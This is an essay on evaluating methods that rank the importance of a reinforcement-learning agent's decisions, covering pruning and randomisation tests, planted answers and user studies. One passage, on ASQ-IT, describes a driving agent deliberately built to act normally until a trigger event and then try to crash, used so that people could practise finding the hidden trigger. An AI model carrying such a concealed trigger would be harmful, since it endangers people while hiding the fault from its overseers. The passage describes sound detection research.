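The second premise holds for the dropped decisions as a group but may not hold for each one. Suppose an agent in front of a doorway sidesteps to the left, then sidesteps back and walks through. If the comparison action is to walk forward, replacing both sidesteps takes the agent straight through the door, but replacing only the second may leave it facing a wall. In that case the second sidestep contributes a lot to the reward, even though replacing both doesn't reduce the reward.

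Pruning doesn't test the third premise, because it never removes the top-ranked decisions, some of which may contribute nothing to the reward. It also can't check their order. Ten kept decisions can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same pruned policy. Trying several cut-offs helps, but each one still tests the decisions only as a group.

The fourth premise fails when one decision can substitute for another. At the one-key door, each pickup contributes zero because the other would still open the door, so a correct ranking by contribution puts both at the bottom. The pruned policy then drops both and never gets through. If a ranking wrongly gives one pickup a high score, the pruned policy keeps that pickup and succeeds.

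The results of Pouget and colleagues support the claim that the top-ranked decisions are together enough to recover most of the reward when this comparison action replaces the others. That is narrower than their conclusion that the ranking is accurate. It is still useful for judging an odd-looking decision, because if the pruned policy drops that decision and does just as well, there is at least one way to earn the reward without it.

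### Objections to the pruning test

One objection is that the same comparison action is used both to build the ranking and to grade it. If that action is to repeat the previous action, a decision to keep walking straight beside lava scores zero, and replacing it in the pruned policy changes nothing. The test therefore can't show that most other actions there would have been fatal.

Using the same comparison action to build and grade a ranking makes sense if the goal is to simplify a policy with that action as its default. Pouget and colleagues could argue that any fair test has to do this, because a contribution has no meaning without a comparison action. They also reran the test with random actions, and their conclusions did not change. But random actions again both built the rankings and graded them. A stricter test would build the ranking with one comparison action and grade it with the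 other.

Pruning also takes the agent into states that the original policy rarely reaches. The pruned policy may fail there because the ranking doesn't include those states, as in Boxing, or because the original policy never learned what to do in them. Neither failure shows that the ranked states are in the wrong order. A pruned policy may also need certain decisions only to repair damage caused by pruning.

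One could reply that the ranking covers some of these states because mutant runs also reach them. Letting the original policy act in unranked states would probably restore the reward in Boxing, but it would weaken the test, because the original policy might then be in control for most of the game.

The third objection is that which ranking wins can depend on whether one counts states or steps. Suppose a policy meets 100 states, one of which takes up half of all steps, while the other 99 share the rest equally. A ranking that recovers the reward by restoring only the common state uses 1% of states and 50% of steps. One that recovers it by restoring 20 of the rare states uses 20% of states but only about 10% of steps. Levin and Chockler found such reversals in Bowling and Krull.

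The best answer to this objection is to report both counts, as both papers do. The share of states is more useful to someone reading a list of decisions, and the share of steps to someone watching an episode. Neither count measures how easy the pruned policy is to understand.

Pouget and colleagues report the best of four formulas at each cut-off, which also makes a ranking look better than it is. If four pruned policies are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. That bias could change the result of a close comparison between two serious methods. Choosing the formula on one set of episodes and measuring the reward on another would avoid it.

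### Randomising the steps that score highest

The fidelity test that Cheng and colleagues used on StateMask replaces the agent's top-ranked decisions with random actions. The more the reward changes, the better the ranking scores.

If randomising the longest unbroken run of high-scoring steps changes the reward much more than randomising an equally long stretch chosen at random, the top steps matter as a group, which is good evidence that the method has found something real. But the test may cover fewer of the top steps than it seems to, because it randomises only that one run. In an episode of 200 steps, the top 10% is 20 steps. If they are scattered and the longest run has three, the other 17 go untested.

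The score also uses the size of the change but ignores its direction, so a run of bad mistakes can score as high as a run of vital moves.

Chance can also change the reward, even when the actions being tested have no effect on it. Suppose a policy wins 80% of its games, and luck alone decides each result after the steps where the tester randomises the actions. Replaying recorded games with new luck will turn a fifth of the wins into losses and four fifths of the losses into wins, so 32% of the results will change. Replaying the same steps with the policy's own actions would also change 32% of them. A tester who skips this control could wrongly conclude that the actions were important.

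For odd-looking decisions, the bottom of the ranking often matters more, and this test doesn't check it. A method that found one vital stretch of steps and gave every other step a random low score would pass.

Cheng and colleagues' other test, which checks whether the return holds steady under the mask, does cover the bottom of the ranking. But the effects of helpful and harmful decisions can cancel out, leaving the return unchanged. If the return changes slightly, the whole change may come from one decision among many that have no effect.

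A more direct test would be to draw 60 decisions at random from the bottom of the ranking and measure with rollouts how much each one matters. If none of them matters, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the low-ranked decisions do. When success rates are near 90%, a margin of about 0.05 requires 280 rollouts per action, or 33,600 in total when comparing two actions per decision. Shen and colleagues did something similar when they resampled actions in 294 states, but they were measuring how criticality varies and did not use the results to grade a finished ranking.

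### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a task in which they know the decisive steps in advance. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* uses a corridor where the agent takes nine steps to a key, picks it up, takes nine more steps to a door and opens it. The researchers labelled critical states in 1,000 episodes, once using a known correct policy and once using the policy their method had improved, and compared how often each state got the label. This frequency had two peaks with the correct policy, and the method's peaks lined up with them.

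The method succeeds on this test, but the test counts a state as critical only if changing the policy there would improve performance. A state where the policy already acts perfectly would not count, however much depends on the action. One state became critical because the starting policy was imperfect. The test therefore shows that the method finds places to improve a policy, which may not be the decisions that earn a finished policy its reward.

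Planted answers are most useful for catching failures. If a method misses an obvious planted step, either the method is bad or its code is wrong. Testing on a corridor with one fatal mistake would quickly reveal the error in a program that used the fault-localisation formulas as printed, which rank the important states last. Planted answers can also show where a method stops working. Emadi, for example, moved the decisive step further from the outcome until a classifier could no longer identify it.

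Success is weaker evidence, because the tasks tend to be simple, with one or two decisive steps planted in a short episode and other steps that have no effect. Shah's artificial failure, for instance, had only three steps. A trained policy may have hundreds of decisions with small, overlapping effects, some of which have backups that a test designer would not think to include.

A harder but more informative test would be to plant a known answer in a real policy. A programmer could make the trained agent on the lava floor turn in a full circle once, at a chosen square, then continue as before. The circle looks very strange, but it takes only four steps and lowers the reward by 0.036, so a good ranking should put it near the bottom. The programmer could also plant a mistake that lowers the reward much more and check that the method distinguishes the two.

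### Whether ranked lists help programmers

Even an accurate ranking may not help anyone. Neither Pouget and colleagues nor Levin and Chockler ran a user study, though both acknowledge the need for one. The evidence on usefulness therefore comes from two studies of programmers that Pouget and colleagues cite.

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave students two programs with one bug each, a Tetris game and a library for reading XML files. Some students also had a list of lines ranked by the Tarantula formula. In the main experiment, with 24 students, the list made no significant difference to the average time on either bug. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those with the list took about 9 minutes to fix the Tetris bug, while those without it took about 14. This result is less secure because the researchers formed the group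 after seeing who had succeeded.

In a follow-up with ten more students, moving the faulty line up or down the list had no significant effect, though groups of five are too small to rule one out. Seeing the faulty line was usually not enough for students to understand what was wrong with it, which may matter more for policies. Of ten students who clicked on the line, only one stopped using the list at that point, and the others kept using it for another ten minutes on average.

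The later study is more encouraging. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, gave 36 professional programmers 16 real bugs from four larger projects:

| | Bugs fixed | Average time per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty line among the first five | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Faulty line in places six to ten | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

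The averages leave out the bugs that people failed to fix, which probably makes the group without a list look faster than it was, so the benefit of having a list is convincing. But the researchers made the lists themselves instead of using a formula. They put the faulty line near the top and ordered the other lines at random. They showed that a good list helps, but did not test whether any method produces one.

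An important decision also differs greatly from a faulty line of code. A programmer with a failing test knows that something is wrong and can fix it by changing the code, whereas the top-ranked decision of a good policy is usually correct, so there may be nothing to fix. I expect a ranking to help most when a policy fails in a known way and the pass condition describes that failure, because that is closest to what the programmers were doing.

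### Whether they help people understand an agent

There are few studies of people and agents, and few of those test importance scores. *BXRL* combines three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning. It counts 105 papers that explain single actions, 192 that explain whole policies, and only 11 that explain a trajectory, for example by showing which steps were critical to the outcome.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often don't test explanations on people, and that those who do tend to ask how satisfied people feel. StateMask's survey of people's intuitions has the second weakness. Gyevnar and Towers recommend tasks with right answers, such as predicting the agent's next action or picking its goal from a list.

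*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) comes closest to testing importance rankings as a debugging tool. It used a driving agent built to behave normally until a certain event, such as being in the second lane above another car, and then try to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Five watched up to 40 clips sorted by HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's best-minus-worst method. The other eight could search for clips by describing the start, the end and what should happen in between.

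The students who could search did better. This can't show that importance-ranked clips are useless, because one group had five people and no group went without an explanation. The result does make sense, though, since a state that triggers a fault need not have a large gap. The students with the search tool could also guess the trigger and look for clips that would refute their guess.

The search tool suits odd-looking decisions for the same reason. In the game Frogger, the researchers noticed that their agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason. A user can search for every clip where it does this while the road ahead is clear. The clips show when the agent hops backwards, but a user must still replace the hop with another action to find out what it contributes to the reward.

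Three other studies from 2025 have tasks with right answers, but a person could do well on them without knowing what any single decision adds to the reward. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people match a written summary or a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips to one of three agents, one of which acts at random. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) trains Ms. Pacman agents on four different goals, one of them irrational by human standards, and asks people to identify the goal from an explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) concerns unexpected actions, but asks which features of the surroundings caused them.

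I found no study that measures whether people's surprise at a decision predicts how much that decision contributes to the policy's reward. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) points out that the usual importance scores don't account for what the viewer already believes about the agent.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would draw states at random from a policy's episodes and ask people to predict the next action. Drawing at random would avoid the bias that comes from studying famous moves. The fewer people who predicted the policy's action, the odder it would be rated. To estimate how much that action contributed to reward, the researchers would compare rollouts that start with it to rollouts that start with the action most people predicted. Until someone does this, there is no good basis for assuming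 that strange decisions are more or less likely to matter than ordinary ones.

### Checking one suspicious decision

A user with doubts about a single decision doesn't need to rank the whole policy. But someone who picks the comparison action after seeing the results can make the same decision look vital or idle, as with the upward turn on the lava floor. The choice should therefore come before any rollouts:

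1. Write down the decision, the action you expected instead, the outcome you will measure, the smallest contribution that would matter, and the number of rollouts.
2. Check that the policy is running as its developers intended. Restore the state, including the policy's memory, and confirm that the policy still takes the suspicious action.
3. Run the planned number of rollouts with the policy's action and the same number with the expected action. Use fresh random numbers for each rollout, or the same ones for each pair if the simulator allows it.
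4. Calculate the difference and its 95% interval. If the whole interval is above your threshold, the decision contributes to the outcome. If it is below minus the threshold, the decision is a mistake. If it fits between the two, the decision is idle compared with the expected action. Otherwise the result is undecided, and you need a new, larger batch.
5. If the decision looks idle, test it again with a random action, and then replace the whole sequence it belongs to. This can reveal a danger that the expected action also avoids, or a habit that works only as a sequence, like the Sokoban agent's circles. Report these as additional results, whatever they show.

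Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the user plans 600 rollouts per action, with separate random numbers. The policy's action succeeds 540 times and the expected action 534 times. The difference is 0.01, with an interval from about −0.025 to 0.045, so the decision is idle by the standard set in advance. With 300 rollouts per action and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.06, and the user could not yet say whether the decision is idle.
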